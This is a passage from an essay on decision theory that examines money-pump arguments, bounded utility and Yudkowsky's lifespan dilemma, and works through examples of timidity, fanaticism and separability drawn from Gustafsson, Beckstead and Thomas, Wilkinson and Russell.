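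Temkin used to conclude that transitivity fails, but he now presents the case as a conflict between several attractive principles, one of which we must reject. He compares himself to a juggler who cannot keep all the balls in the air but cannot bear to drop any.

The conflict also has a psychological explanation. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* attributes the cyclic judgements about pain partly to similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut in which people ignore a feature on which two options are nearly alike and decide by one on which they clearly differ. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.998 are nearly alike, while ten years and a hundred are not, so the shortcut would favour every one of the devil's trades. This gives some reason to distrust the appeal of the single steps, which helps defenders of a ceiling as well as defenders of transitivity. But the shortcut can't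 fully explain that appeal, because a person who carefully multiplies the number of lives saved by the probability of saving them takes the small difference into account and still finds every step an improvement.

### What a money pump shows

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is that they expose a person to a money pump. The simplest version of this argument is weak because, as Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a person who knows which offers are coming can see where the trades lead and decline one before losing any money. Gustafsson therefore defends a version that works against people with foresight and applies to a cycle of any length.

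Take a person who prefers each of the devil's deals to the one before, but prefers the sure year to deal 50,000. This person holds the sure year. An exploiter announces the following offers, which stop as soon as the person accepts one:

1. Pay a penny and keep the sure year.
2. Swap the sure year for deal 50,000.
3. Swap it for deal 49,999, and so on down to deal 1.

The person can predict what they would do at the last offer. If only deal 1 were left, they would take it, because they prefer it to the sure year. So an offer of deal 2 would be a choice between deals 2 and 1, and they would take deal 2. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, up to deal 50,000, which they would take because refusing would lead to deal 49,999. The first offer is therefore in effect a choice between the sure year for a penny and almost certain death. They pay the penny, although they could have kept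 the year for free by refusing every offer.

A person might try to escape by resolving at the outset to refuse every offer. Gustafsson objects that following this plan would at some point mean choosing one option while preferring another, all things considered. If they change their preferences to make the plan easier to follow, they have given up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticize.

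One could also deny transitivity without accepting a cycle, for instance by being indifferent between the sure year and deal 50,000. Gustafsson replies that a small charge should break a tie. If deal 50,000 came with a small enough charge, the person would still prefer it to deal 49,999 but would now prefer the sure year to deal 50,000, so their preferences would again form a cycle.

*Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* quotes another reply by Temkin, that a money pump shows only that it is irrational to keep cyclic preferences and act on them repeatedly. The paper answers that cyclic judgements cause trouble even in a single choice. Suppose the person may pick any of the 50,001 tickets. Every ticket is worse than some other, so they cannot follow a rule of choosing one that no other beats. If they conclude that any choice is as good as another and pick at random, they have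 a 95% chance of getting a ticket with less than a one-in-ten chance of survival.

### Very long cycles

The cycle in the devil's deals has 50,001 members, and one made from Omega's offers would have about 2.3 billion. Gustafsson's exploiter needs only one trade, so the tedium of a long cycle protects no one. But the person has to work back through every later offer, trusting that they would reason correctly at each stage. Gustafsson limits this assumption to stages the person could reach without having already chosen irrationally, though a chain of billions of inferences is still far beyond any human. He also argues that a money pump only has to be possible, since whether preferences are rational should not depend on the luck of never meeting an exploiter. Someone who takes the devil's offers seriously as a thought experiment can't easily object that this exploiter is unrealistic.

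Length matters more to the question of which preference is at fault. The money pump shows at most that something is wrong with the set of preferences as a whole. In a cycle of three, there is serious reason to doubt each preference, but in a cycle of 50,001, nearly all of them could be correct. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* argues that the longer and finer a series is, the less credible it is that every step is an improvement. A person who was 99.99% sure that each of 50,000 steps was an improvement, and whose doubts about them were independent, should be less than 1% sure that they all were. This figure is too low, because the same reason supports every step and so the doubts are not independent. But the calculation shows how someone can find each deal compelling and still reasonably suspect that one of them is not an improvement. The length of the chain therefore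 supports timidity more than it supports denying transitivity.

Denying transitivity also does little to settle what the person should do, because they still have to end up with one of the tickets. If they stop before deal 50,000, they turn down a trade they consider an improvement, and if they accept every deal, they will almost certainly be dead by morning.

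## Where a bounded agent refuses, and whether refusing is incoherent

A person who keeps transitivity and rejects fanaticism has to turn down one of Omega's offers, however long the life on offer. If they maximize expected utility and their utility has a ceiling, simple arithmetic shows which offer they refuse and how much of their original chance of survival is left by then. The same arithmetic also answers most of the charges that refusing is incoherent.

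### The acceptance rule

Set the utility of death within the hour at 0 and the ceiling at 1. An agent with a chance p of living x years, and death otherwise, exchanges it for a chance q of living y years only if

q × u(y) > p × u(x).

In the first round of the lifespan dilemma, q is always 0.999999 × p, so the agent refuses every further trade once u(x) reaches 0.999999.

The rule also limits how far a series of trades can reduce the chance of survival. Suppose the agent starts with a chance p₀ of living x₀ years.

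1. Every trade it accepts raises its expected utility, so after n trades pₙ × u(xₙ) is greater than p₀ × u(x₀).
2. No utility exceeds 1, so pₙ is at least as large as pₙ × u(xₙ).
3. Therefore pₙ is greater than p₀ × u(x₀).

This floor depends only on the starting chance of survival and how close the starting life's value is to the ceiling, however fast the lifespans grow, however little each trade lowers the chance of survival, and however many trades Omega offers. With a starting chance of 80% and a starting life worth 90% of the ceiling, the agent's chance of survival stays above 72%. If the starting life is worth only a millionth of the ceiling, the floor is 8 in 10 million, and the agent may end up nearly as certain to die as one without a ceiling.

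Omega can bring the agent close to the floor only by making each new life barely good enough to accept. If each trade cuts the probability of survival by a millionth of its current value, this takes about 105,000 trades when the starting life is worth 0.9, and about 13.8 million when it is worth a millionth. More generous offers end the chain sooner, because once the agent has accepted a life near the ceiling, later trades can add almost no utility.

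### An agent that stops at 79.75%

Omega's lifespans are towers of tens, so it is convenient to define utility by the height of the tower, h. Let u = h/(h + 10), which is 0 for death within the hour, one half at a height of ten, and always less than 1. The starting life of 10^^3 years has a utility of 3/13, or about 0.23. The agent accepts the next trade if

0.999999 × (h + 1)/(h + 11) > h/(h + 10),

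which simplifies to (h + 1)(h + 10) < 10,000,000. The condition holds up to a height of 3,156 and fails at 3,157. The agent therefore accepts 3,154 trades and refuses the next, with a 79.75% chance of living 10^^3,157 years.

One commenter under *The Lifespan Dilemma* suggested that the risk of death gets worse with each trade, since the person has a longer life to lose. Another replied that the prize grows far faster than the loss. The reply is right about an agent who counts years or their logarithm, but the first commenter's reasoning works for the bounded agent. In the first trade, the possible gain outweighs the risk by a factor of about 190,000. By the trade that the agent refuses, the life at stake is worth almost the whole ceiling. One more ten on the tower would add 0.9967 millionths of the ceiling, and the added risk would subtract 0.9968 millionths.

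The agent might start trading again if Omega made a better offer, such as doubling the height of the tower. The tower-height agent without a ceiling had the same weakness, and Omega could exploit it forever. With the ceiling, no series of offers can take the agent's probability of the long life below 0.8 × 3/13, or about 18.5%. Once the tower is 9,999,990 tens high, no lifespan is worth giving up another millionth of the remaining probability.

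In Yudkowsky's second round, each trade tetrates the lifespan in exchange for a ten-billionth of the chance of survival. The agent accepts the first trade, which raises its expected utility from 0.4 to almost 0.8. It refuses the second because the lifespan is already a tower of 10^^10 tens, and its utility is below the ceiling by far less than a ten-billionth. The agent ends with a 79.999999992% chance of survival.

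The results depend heavily on the number 10 in the formula, which is the height at which utility reaches half the ceiling. The table shows the first-round results for other values of this height.

| Height at half the ceiling | Utility of the starting life | Floor on survival | Trades accepted | Chance of survival at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 60% | 996 | 79.92% |
| 10 | 0.23 | 18.5% | 3,154 | 79.75% |
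| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.24% | 31,124 | 77.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.00024% | 618,031 | 43.1% |

An agent with a utility ceiling always refuses at some point in the chain, but it refuses early only if it already has a good part of the utility the ceiling allows. The agent in the last row gives up nearly half of its original chance before it refuses, and better-designed offers could reduce that chance to a few in a million. The commenter who wanted to stop at about 79% behaves like an agent whose utility reaches half the ceiling at a height of about 160.

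### Preference reversal and regret

A bounded agent can reject the end of the chain without reversing a preference, because it doesn't find every step attractive. Yudkowsky's charge that anyone who rejects the end must reverse a preference somewhere along the chain is true of a person who does. In the example with a half-height of 10, expected utility rises from 0.185 at the start to 0.795 after 3,154 trades, then falls with every later trade. It is below its starting value after about 1.47 million trades and practically zero after 2.3 billion. If the agent could choose from the full list of prospects in advance, it would pick the one at which it stops.

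Another commenter argued that a person who lives for an immense time will discover new things to enjoy, so their idea of how good a life can be will expand. At the end of that life they may regret having refused a longer one. If they can foresee this regret, the commenter said, their refusal is inconsistent by their own later standards.

The reply in the same exchange was that a person can also regret accepting. Someone who accepts one more offer and loses has an hour left in which to wish they had stopped. The two regrets need to be weighed by probability and size, which the acceptance rule does. The objection is stronger if the person expects their values to change. But someone who thinks a longer life would reveal goods they cannot yet imagine has a reason to give long lives a higher utility now. That is an argument for a higher ceiling, or for none, and it doesn't show that a person with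 a settled ceiling is inconsistent.

### Money pumps

The bounded agent accepts a trade only if it raises the agent's expected utility. A finite series of such trades cannot leave the agent with its original prospect minus a penny, so no finite money pump can exploit it. Foresight doesn't help the exploiter, because Gustafsson's scheme requires cyclic preferences and the agent ranks all the prospects in a single order.

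This protection comes from maximizing expected utility, so an unbounded agent also has it over finitely many trades. An unbounded agent who follows Omega to near-certain death will not pay to reverse the trades, because it thinks they were good ones. But an unbounded agent can lose over an infinite series of bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a LessWrong essay defending bounded utility, relies partly on one such series, devised by the philosopher Vann McGee.

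### Why stop there?

The complaint that nothing is special about stopping at 78.5% can be about the choice or about the utility function behind it.

The utility function determines which trade the agent refuses. An agent with a half-height of 10 accepts the 3,154th trade because the expected gain is larger than the expected loss, and refuses the 3,155th because the loss is larger. Some commenters proposed stopping at an arbitrary point instead. One advised refusing some step because human motivations do not form a consistent whole. Another proposed accepting each offer with a probability of 99.999%, which would mean accepting about 100,000 trades on average and keeping an average survival chance of about 73%. Both methods would probably save the person's life, but the person would be turning down an offer they preferred to accept.

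The utility function may be arbitrary, since decision theory doesn't require the half-height to be 10 rather than 11. But agents without a ceiling have such exact points too. *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* describes a patient who will die within weeks unless they have an operation, which will lead either to a long and happy life or to immediate death. If the patient's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, there is exactly one probability of success at which they are indifferent, and they refuse the operation at anything lower. Nobody thinks the patient irrational for being unable to explain why that probability is, say, 31% and not 32%. One of Yudkowsky's readers made the same comparison, saying that the stopping point is no more arbitrary than any other point of indifference.

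The exact stopping point also matters little. With a half-height of 11, the agent accepts 3,308 trades instead of 3,154 and stops at 79.74% instead of 79.75%. If the original agent stopped a hundred trades too early, it would lose about three millionths of its expected utility. Stopping at one trade or the next gives this agent almost equally good prospects, because the prizes hardly differ in utility. The choice seems to demand a reason because the prizes differ so vastly in years.

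That answer moves the dispute to the utility function. A critic can still ask how a tower of 3,158 tens could be worth only a millionth more than a tower of 3,157.

### The penny near the ceiling

Omega's offer to lengthen the life from 10^^3 to 10^^4 years for a penny raises this doubt without changing the risk, since the odds stay at 80%. The agent from the first section assigns x years a utility of x/(x + 100). At 10^^3 years, its utility is so close to the ceiling that the remaining distance, written as a decimal, has almost ten billion zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit. If a penny is worth even a trillionth of a trillionth of the ceiling, the agent refuses the offer.

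An agent who measures utility by the height of the tower would pay at first. If its utility reaches half the ceiling at a height of 10, and a penny is worth a trillionth of the ceiling, it keeps paying to add one ten at a time until the tower is about 2.8 million tens high. A different function can postpone the refusal, but under any bounded utility function for lifespan, there is a point beyond which living longer isn't worth a penny of fixed value.

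The penny doesn't have to have a fixed value, however. Suppose the agent adds up all the good things in a life, pennies included, and its utility is a bounded function that rises with the total. If the longer life were certain, the agent would pay, since the total would be greater. At 80%, it still refuses, because it would also be a penny poorer if it died within the hour. The total is small in that outcome, so a penny makes more difference to utility there than all the extra years do in the other outcome. The agent would pay if Omega collected the penny only from survivors, so it does care about the extra years, but it is extremely reluctant to give up anything in the outcome in which it has least.

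Refusing the trade may seem absurd, but it violates none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which require preferences to be consistent with one another but don't restrict what an agent should value. An agent who would exchange a century of life for a better view of one blade of grass could satisfy them too. Meeting these conditions therefore answers the charge of incoherence but does little to justify a ceiling. The remaining question is whether a ceiling on the value of a life is believable.

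Beckstead and Thomas think a limit on value is perhaps the most natural explanation for refusing one of the devil's deals. It would be strange to refuse a slight risk if the deal offered a much better life, but not if it offered one that was longer though hardly better.

### Is the value of a life bounded?

The best-known argument that a very long life would not be worth having comes from Bernard Williams. He discussed Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has become bored with life at 342. *Value in Very Long Lives* (Greene 2017) explains that Williams thought a person needs "categorical" desires, which give them a reason to go on living. A desire for dental treatment isn't one, because it matters only if the person is going to live anyway. Williams also thought that having a character means being drawn to a limited range of experiences, so a person who keeps the same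 character for long enough will have them all and get bored.

A utility ceiling requires only that extra years add less and less utility, with a finite total. The claim that long lives become tedious is stronger, because it implies that utility peaks at some finite lifespan and then levels off or falls. A person whose utility peaked at a thousand years would refuse Omega's first offer even if it carried no risk.

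Greene replies to Williams that boredom depends on remembering the repetition. Dinner at a favourite restaurant can seem fresh to someone who has forgotten the last one. A person whose memories faded slowly, as human memories do, could repeat the same experiences every few hundred years without noticing. Medicine might also help, since treating depression alters the brain without turning the patient into someone else. Greene is also wary of how much the debate relies on imagination. The philosopher Thomas Nagel could not imagine becoming tired of life and wondered whether Williams was simply more easily bored.

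Fading memory may keep a long life pleasant without making it better and better. Greene leaves open the view that extra time eventually stops adding to a life's value. As possible support, Greene mentions Ben Bramble's claim that repeated pleasures add nothing to lifetime welfare and the central importance David Blumenfeld gives to real novelty. Greene suspects that people often believe in an upper limit because of misplaced worries about boredom, but does not try to refute the view.

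If only new experiences count, the size of the mind limits how much a longer life can add. The number of possible states of the quadrillion-bit mind in Yudkowsky's case for the first trade is about 1 followed by 300 trillion zeros. At one state a second, Omega's starting lifespan, which in years is 1 followed by ten billion zeros, is too short to go through them all, but the lifespan after the first trade is long enough to go through them many times. For a mind that stayed that size, the second trade would add only repetition.

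Yudkowsky answers that the mind should grow. In his essays on fun theory, he argues that learning is enjoyable but uses up its material, since nobody can have the same stroke of genius twice. A more intelligent mind has more to discover. He does not want to solve the problem by making people enjoy repetition. *Complex Novelty* opens with a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* whose software imposes a new passion at random intervals. The character has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

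According to a summary of Yudkowsky's essay *Continuous Improvement*, a mind's lifespan depends on how fast value can increase as the mind gets larger and how fast it must increase for the life to go well. If a good life requires twice as many resources each century as it did the century before, a mind with a fixed stock of resources has a worthwhile lifespan proportional only to the logarithm of that stock. This makes Omega's offers far less valuable, but their value still has no upper limit because logarithms are unbounded.

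Yudkowsky's claim that fun need not run out does not show that utility is unbounded either. A life could contain endless new experiences, each adding half as much value as the last, and its total value would never exceed twice the value of the first. One of his readers also doubted that he had shown fun to be endless. Mathematics will always supply new challenges, the reader wrote, but inventing yet another way to sort a list may not be fun for someone with no worries about health, wealth or status. Whether endless new experiences would make utility unbounded depends on how fast their value declines, and neither Williams's argument about boredom nor Yudkowsky's argument about novelty settles that.

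A person might reasonably be unsure of the answer. Gorman concludes that Williams's argument supports only a weaker claim, that some people might enjoy immortality but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. That is a sensible reason to demand better odds from Omega, but it does not put a ceiling on utility. Suppose a person thinks there is a 99% chance that the value of their life is limited and a 1% chance that it grows without limit as they live longer. If they average the two possibilities on a common scale, the average also grows without limit. The person's utility function is bounded only if they rule out unlimited value or expect endless life to be bad enough in the other cases to cancel it.

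Caring less about the distant future can also put a ceiling on utility. An economically minded commenter suggested discounting each year's enjoyment by a constant factor, so that immortality has a finite present value. If each year counts for 1% less than the one before and all years are equally enjoyable, a hundred years is worth 63% of living for ever. The person would be indifferent between a hundred years for certain and a 63% chance of immortality, and would refuse Omega's first offer. The total is finite only if enjoyment grows more slowly than the discount shrinks it, so a life that kept improving by 2% a year would have no ceiling. The view also implies that people should barely care about what happens to them in a thousand years, which many would not accept on reflection.

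### Reporting a bound or adopting one

These arguments leave the value of a very long life uncertain, so a defender of bounded utility may appeal to introspection, as *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* does. Its author tries to imagine an ideal world and finds that further improvements matter less and less, as though approaching an optimum. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would not experience this, since another paper clip would always be worth as much as the last. In the comments, the author agreed that the essay should have put this observation first and the mathematics in an appendix.

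A commenter had asked for a reason why extra happiness should provide less utility, besides avoiding a paradox. The request is fair, since a person who adopts a ceiling only to escape Omega's offers isn't describing their own values. But introspection about ideal worlds is weak evidence for a ceiling. The feeling of approaching an optimum may come from a failure to imagine larger numbers or, as the same commenter suggested, from people's tendency to get used to what they have.

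Another commenter predicted that an agent near its ceiling would suffer "utility death", caring less about each new thing until it cared about nothing. This confuses the utility of a whole life with how its days feel. A person near the ceiling could enjoy each day as much as the first and still be unwilling to risk the life they have for a longer one. The objection is stronger against someone who believes that the days themselves become less valuable, because they must explain why a delightful day should count for less after many others.

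One reader of the essay raised a dilemma for anyone trying to find their own utility ceiling. A bound within ordinary reach looks like the insensitivity to large numbers that psychologists find in people's judgements, while an astronomically high one makes no practical difference. The author replied that the bound was very high, above any hopes for humanity, though not wildly above them.

The acceptance rule suggests a more exact method, which needn't involve tiny probabilities. Suppose a person is certain to get the starting life, and Omega offers to exchange it for a chance of a longer one, with death within the hour otherwise. The person can name any lifespan, and we ask for the lowest chance they would accept. If no lifespan could persuade them to take an even chance of dying, their present life is worth at least half the ceiling. If they would accept a one-in-ten chance of the longer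 life but nothing lower, their present life is worth a tenth of the ceiling. If they would accept any chance, however small, for a long enough life, their utility is unbounded. Multiplying the lowest acceptable chance by 0.8 gives the survival floor in Yudkowsky's dilemma, which is 40% for someone who stops at one half and 8% for someone who stops at one in ten.

Refusing one gamble proves little, so the question must be about every possible lifespan. One of Yudkowsky's commenters would rather have an ordinary lifespan for certain than a coin toss between immediate death and ten lifespans. If a lifespan is 80 years, the agent with utility x/(x + 100) is exactly indifferent between the two. The logarithmic agent refuses the coin toss, as the commenter does, even though its utility has no ceiling.

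Some people may insist that no lifespan is worth an even chance of death, but also that a long enough life is always worth a millionth of their chance of survival. These answers are inconsistent, because about 693,000 such trades would halve that chance. They can't find their ceiling by introspection, because no utility function matches everything they say. For them, adopting a ceiling means trusting their judgement about the even chance of death over their judgement about the single trades.

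## What bounded utility costs: caution and dependence on unaffected lives

A person who adopts a utility ceiling to escape Omega's offers must also apply it to every other choice, including choices about other people. Avoiding fanaticism about saving lives requires a ceiling on the value of a whole world as well as on the value of one life. Most objections to bounded utility concern this larger ceiling. Critics argue that it makes an agent absurdly cautious, and that it makes the best option depend on the lives of people whom the choice cannot affect.

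*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organization Forethought, describes a view of this kind called bounded total utilitarianism. One adds up everyone's well-being and applies a function that rises with the total but never passes some limit. The article gives the view some intuitive support by imagining a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily, in freedom and at peace, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. Intuitively, however good another future might be, a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of near-term extinction would not be better than the certainty of this utopia.

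That intuition implies a ceiling for an agent who maximizes expected utility, but it barely constrains how high the ceiling is. If extinction has a utility of 0, refusing every such gamble shows only that the utopia is worth at least a thousandth of the ceiling. The article considers the argument that a low ceiling could justify caring only about preventing extinction and comparable catastrophes, because almost any other future would come close to the ceiling. It finds this argument inadequate.

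### Caution at even odds

Beckstead and Thomas offer a choice between two bets on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 10¹⁰ happy years | an hour of misery |
| Bet B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | an hour and one second of misery |

Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years bring a life extremely close to its utility ceiling. The extra years in bet B then add almost nothing, and the extra second of misery can outweigh them, leading a bounded agent to prefer bet A. This choice seems odd, and a defender of bounded utility can't blame that on people's inability to grasp tiny probabilities, because the bets don't involve any.

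Whether a particular agent chooses A depends on how fast its utility approaches the ceiling. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good, the agent who assigns x years a utility of x/(x + 100) chooses B, because the longer life adds about a hundred-millionth of the ceiling and the extra second subtracts only about three ten-billionths. It would choose A if the shorter life lasted more than about 315 billion years. Any bounded agent switches to A at some length, for the same reason that a longer life eventually isn't worth Omega's penny.

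The defender's reply depends on what the ceiling represents. If it reflects a limit to how good a life can be, preferring A is no stranger than the limit itself, because the two long lives are almost equally good and the extra second of misery is a real loss. If the ceiling expresses an attitude to risk, the choice is harder to defend. The person then agrees that 10⁸⁰ years could be vastly better than 10¹⁰, but still won't risk one more second of misery on a coin toss that could win the longer life. In Buchak's theory, a strongly risk-seeking function r could offset this caution, but Beckstead and Thomas object that the agent would then take implausible risks in ordinary choices.

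A bounded agent's caution also varies with the size of the stakes. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for scale independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. The agent with utility x/(x + 100) violates this principle. It prefers a 90% chance of 2 units to 1 unit for certain, is indifferent between a 90% chance of 800 units and a certain 400, and prefers the certain payoff at any larger scale.

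Wilkinson accepts such a change of mind about money or apples, since each extra dollar or apple may be worth less than the last, but not about value itself, since every unit of value is by definition worth the same. He adds that a theory of value may provide only the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes, with no natural zero or unit. If so, an agent who treats large gambles differently from small ones is using information that the theory doesn't provide.

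A defender can answer that numbers of lives have a natural zero and unit, so "a million lives" means the same on any scale. Wilkinson considers a theory that builds in such a scale, but finds it more complicated and sees no independent reason for it. The same problem also arises for some unbounded utility functions. An agent with logarithmic utility switches to the certain payoff as the stakes grow, although one with square-root utility does not.

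### A thousand small sacrifices

When a timid agent refuses a slight drop in the probability of saving many people, its defender can say that even a small loss in the chance of an enormous benefit is serious. Beckstead and Thomas devised an argument to rule out this defence.

1. Start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, which depends on a raffle. If the golden ticket comes up, a mechanism saves them.
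2. Change the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 people but has a 1% failure rate, and saves 999 if it fails. There is now a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people, and a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.
3. Repeat the change. Each time, the number saved if the mechanism works grows tenfold, and the number saved if it fails drops by one.
4. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and no chance of saving anyone otherwise.

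If every change is an improvement, transitivity implies that the final prospect is better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, which contradicts any theory that is timid about these numbers. The same construction can be adapted to theories whose timidity begins at different numbers.

If an agent's utility from saving n people is n/(n + 10), saving 1,000 people gives it just over 99% of its utility ceiling. It therefore prefers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 to a 9.9% chance of saving any number. It accepts the first five changes, which bring the prospect to a 9.9% chance of saving 100 million people and a 0.1% chance of saving 995. It refuses the sixth, which would save 900 million more people if the mechanism worked and one fewer if it failed, even though the mechanism is 99 times as likely to work as to fail. An agent with a higher ceiling refuses a similar change when the numbers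 are larger.

The refusal is consistent, but the agent's defender can no longer appeal to the importance of a slightly smaller chance of something enormous. The agent is protecting a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one more person, and the defender must claim that this chance matters more than 900 million additional rescues. As with the devil's deals, this is harder to accept about other people's lives than about extra years of one's own.

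### Lives in another galaxy

An agent near its utility ceiling treats every further improvement as almost worthless, and it may be near the ceiling because of events it cannot affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine being able to greatly improve the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty. They find it implausible that doing so would have only trivial value just because many good things had happened long ago in remote galaxies.

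Their general argument uses three prospects, shown below with smaller numbers than they use. Each entry gives the total number of good lives in the universe beyond some fixed baseline.

| | 50% chance | 0.05% chance | 49.95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | 10 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 billion | 10 billion | 0 |
| Option C | 10 trillion + 10 billion | 0 | 0 |

The agent cannot affect the 10 billion lives in the top row, which are in another galaxy. Option B therefore gives a 0.05% chance of creating 10 billion lives, and option C gives a 50% chance of creating 10 trillion. C is a thousand times as likely to succeed and would create a thousand times as many people.

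Suppose that n good lives have a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000). With 10 billion lives, utility is already within a ten-thousandth of its ceiling. Option C adds people only in the case where the distant galaxy is full, so it raises expected utility by about 0.00005. Option B adds people only in the case where the universe would otherwise be empty, and it raises expected utility by about 0.0005, so the agent prefers B. If the agent knew that the distant galaxy was empty, it would value C about a thousand times as much as B.

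A defender might describe B as insurance against an empty universe. It is reasonable to want such insurance, but few people would give up a 50% chance of creating 10 trillion good lives for it. The example also relies on a coincidence, because C succeeds exactly when the distant lives exist. If C's success were independent of what happened in the other galaxy, C would often succeed in an otherwise empty universe, and the bounded agent would strongly prefer it.

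### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

A related objection does not depend on a coincidence. In the early 1980s, Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit used ancient Egypt to criticize the view that a population is better if its average well-being is higher. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects whether the child would raise the average over everyone who has ever lived. But surely the happiness of the ancient Egyptians is irrelevant to whether someone should have a child now.

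Wilkinson turns this into an argument against avoiding fanaticism. It starts from background independence, the principle that adding the same known amount of value to every outcome of two gambles should not change which is better. Suppose an agent assigns a total of n good lives a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000), and can either save a million people for certain or take a 60% chance of saving two million. With no other good lives in the total, the certain rescue has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4. With more than three million other good lives in the total, the agent prefers the gamble, so its choice today could depend on how many people lived good lives in ancient Egypt.

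The same thing can happen within one life. Suppose a person's utility is x/(x + 100), where x is their total lifespan in years, and they must choose between 100 more years for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of 200 more years and a 40% chance of immediate death. Someone who has already lived more than 300 years takes the gamble and a younger person refuses it, so a person who had forgotten their age would need to find it out before deciding.

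Some bounded functions avoid this dependence. Russell describes one on which n good lives have a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards 0 without reaching it. Adding m lives to every option multiplies all the utilities by 2⁻ᵐ, so their order stays the same. But if n counts millions of lives, the agent always prefers one more million for certain to an even chance of any larger number, whatever the existing population. And if the function is extended to unhappy lives, with n below zero, utility falls without limit and the agent becomes fanatical about avoiding suffering. Russell also proves that background independence, together with several other plausible principles, implies fanaticism about gains or about losses. An agent with both a ceiling and a floor must therefore give up at least one of these principles.

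Wilkinson next considers people who accept background independence but reject fanaticism. They think that, for some tiny probability, no prize is large enough to make the risky option better than a certain modest good. But they may be uncertain how much value the distant past contained. One prospect stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to turn out that well or better, and for some outcomes it is more likely to. Almost everyone accepts that a dominant prospect is better. Tarsney proved that, with the right kind of uncertainty about the past, the risky option stochastically dominates the certain one if its prize is large enough and the past's value is included in both options. Uncertainty about the past can therefore reverse these people's choice.

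This leads to what Wilkinson calls the Indology objection. Suppose a person is uncertain about the value of what happened in the Indus Valley civilization, a Bronze Age society less well understood than ancient Egypt, and that years of research could remove this uncertainty. By background independence, the person knows that whatever they discover, they will judge the risky option no better than the safe one. Yet until they do the research, they must judge the risky option better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

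An agent who maximizes bounded expected utility has a good answer to the Indology objection. It evaluates an uncertain past by averaging its evaluations of the possible pasts, so if it would prefer the safe option after every possible discovery, it prefers that option now. But this requires it to reject background independence whenever that principle conflicts with the averaging, so the Egyptology objection applies to it in full.

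Fanatics also face a difficulty in pressing the Indology objection. Wilkinson's argument assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. Russell calls this principle negative reflection and proves that, together with stochastic dominance, it rules out fanaticism. The proof uses St Petersburg-style gambles, which a fanatic values above each of their possible results. Given two such independent gambles, one slightly better than the other, a fanatic prefers the better one, but knows that whatever its result turns out to be, they would not prefer that result to the other gamble.

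### Separability against fanaticism

The galaxy argument and the Egyptology objection both rely on separability, the principle that things a choice cannot affect should not alter which option is better. In its general form, separability means that adding the same background prospect to two options never changes their ranking. If only the number of good lives matters, this contradicts stochastic dominance. Russell credits Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) with the underlying result and Zachary Goodsell (2021) with applying it to populations.

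The proof begins with a lottery W, which creates 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7, and so on). An extra coin flip determines which prizes occur together.

| | Heads, W gives 2 | Heads, W gives 4 | Heads, W gives 8 | Tails, W gives 2 | Tails, W gives 4 | Tails, W gives 8 |
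|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| W twice | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

1. W stochastically dominates X and Y, so W is better than either.
2. Imagine X in this galaxy and Y in a distant one. By separability, replacing X with W is an improvement whatever happens in the distant galaxy, and replacing Y with W is another.
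3. W in both galaxies is therefore better than X in one and Y in the other.
4. But the two combinations create exactly the same number of people in every case, so neither can be better.

This result weakens the argument from separability to fanaticism. Like an agent with bounded utility, a fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance and cares only about the number of lives must sometimes let distant lives affect a choice. Russell concludes that we should also be much less confident in our judgements about particular cases, such as the distant galaxy.

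One could restrict separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance, and Russell shows that it still supports fanaticism on the same assumptions about value. But he is unsure what reason there could be to accept the restricted principle that would not equally support the general one.

A bounded agent can even keep separability in full if it cares about more than the total number of lives. Russell's example gives nearby and distant events separate bounded utility functions and adds the results. Distant events then contribute the same amount whatever the agent does here, so they cannot change how it ranks its options. But the location of lives now matters. Suppose that n lives in either region have a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000). Two million lives in each region then have a total utility of 4/3, while no number of lives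 in a single region has a utility above 1, so the agent prefers four million people spread evenly over two regions to a trillion in one. The agent also needs a principled boundary between regions, which is hard to find if a life is worth the same everywhere.

### Wilkinson's narrower principle

Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, restricts separability differently. Restricting it to prospects with finitely many outcomes would still allow a choice today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game. People's uncertainty about the distant past also allows infinitely many possible values. Wilkinson therefore proposes that a background prospect should make no difference if it is probabilistically independent of the options, meaning that the result of either option would give no information about the background.

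The events of ancient Egypt are usually independent of what someone does today. The same tosses settle all the lotteries in Goodsell's and Russell's argument, so those lotteries are not independent of one another and the restricted principle does not produce the contradiction. Wilkinson finds no other contradiction with stochastic dominance or fanaticism, though he does not prove that there is none.

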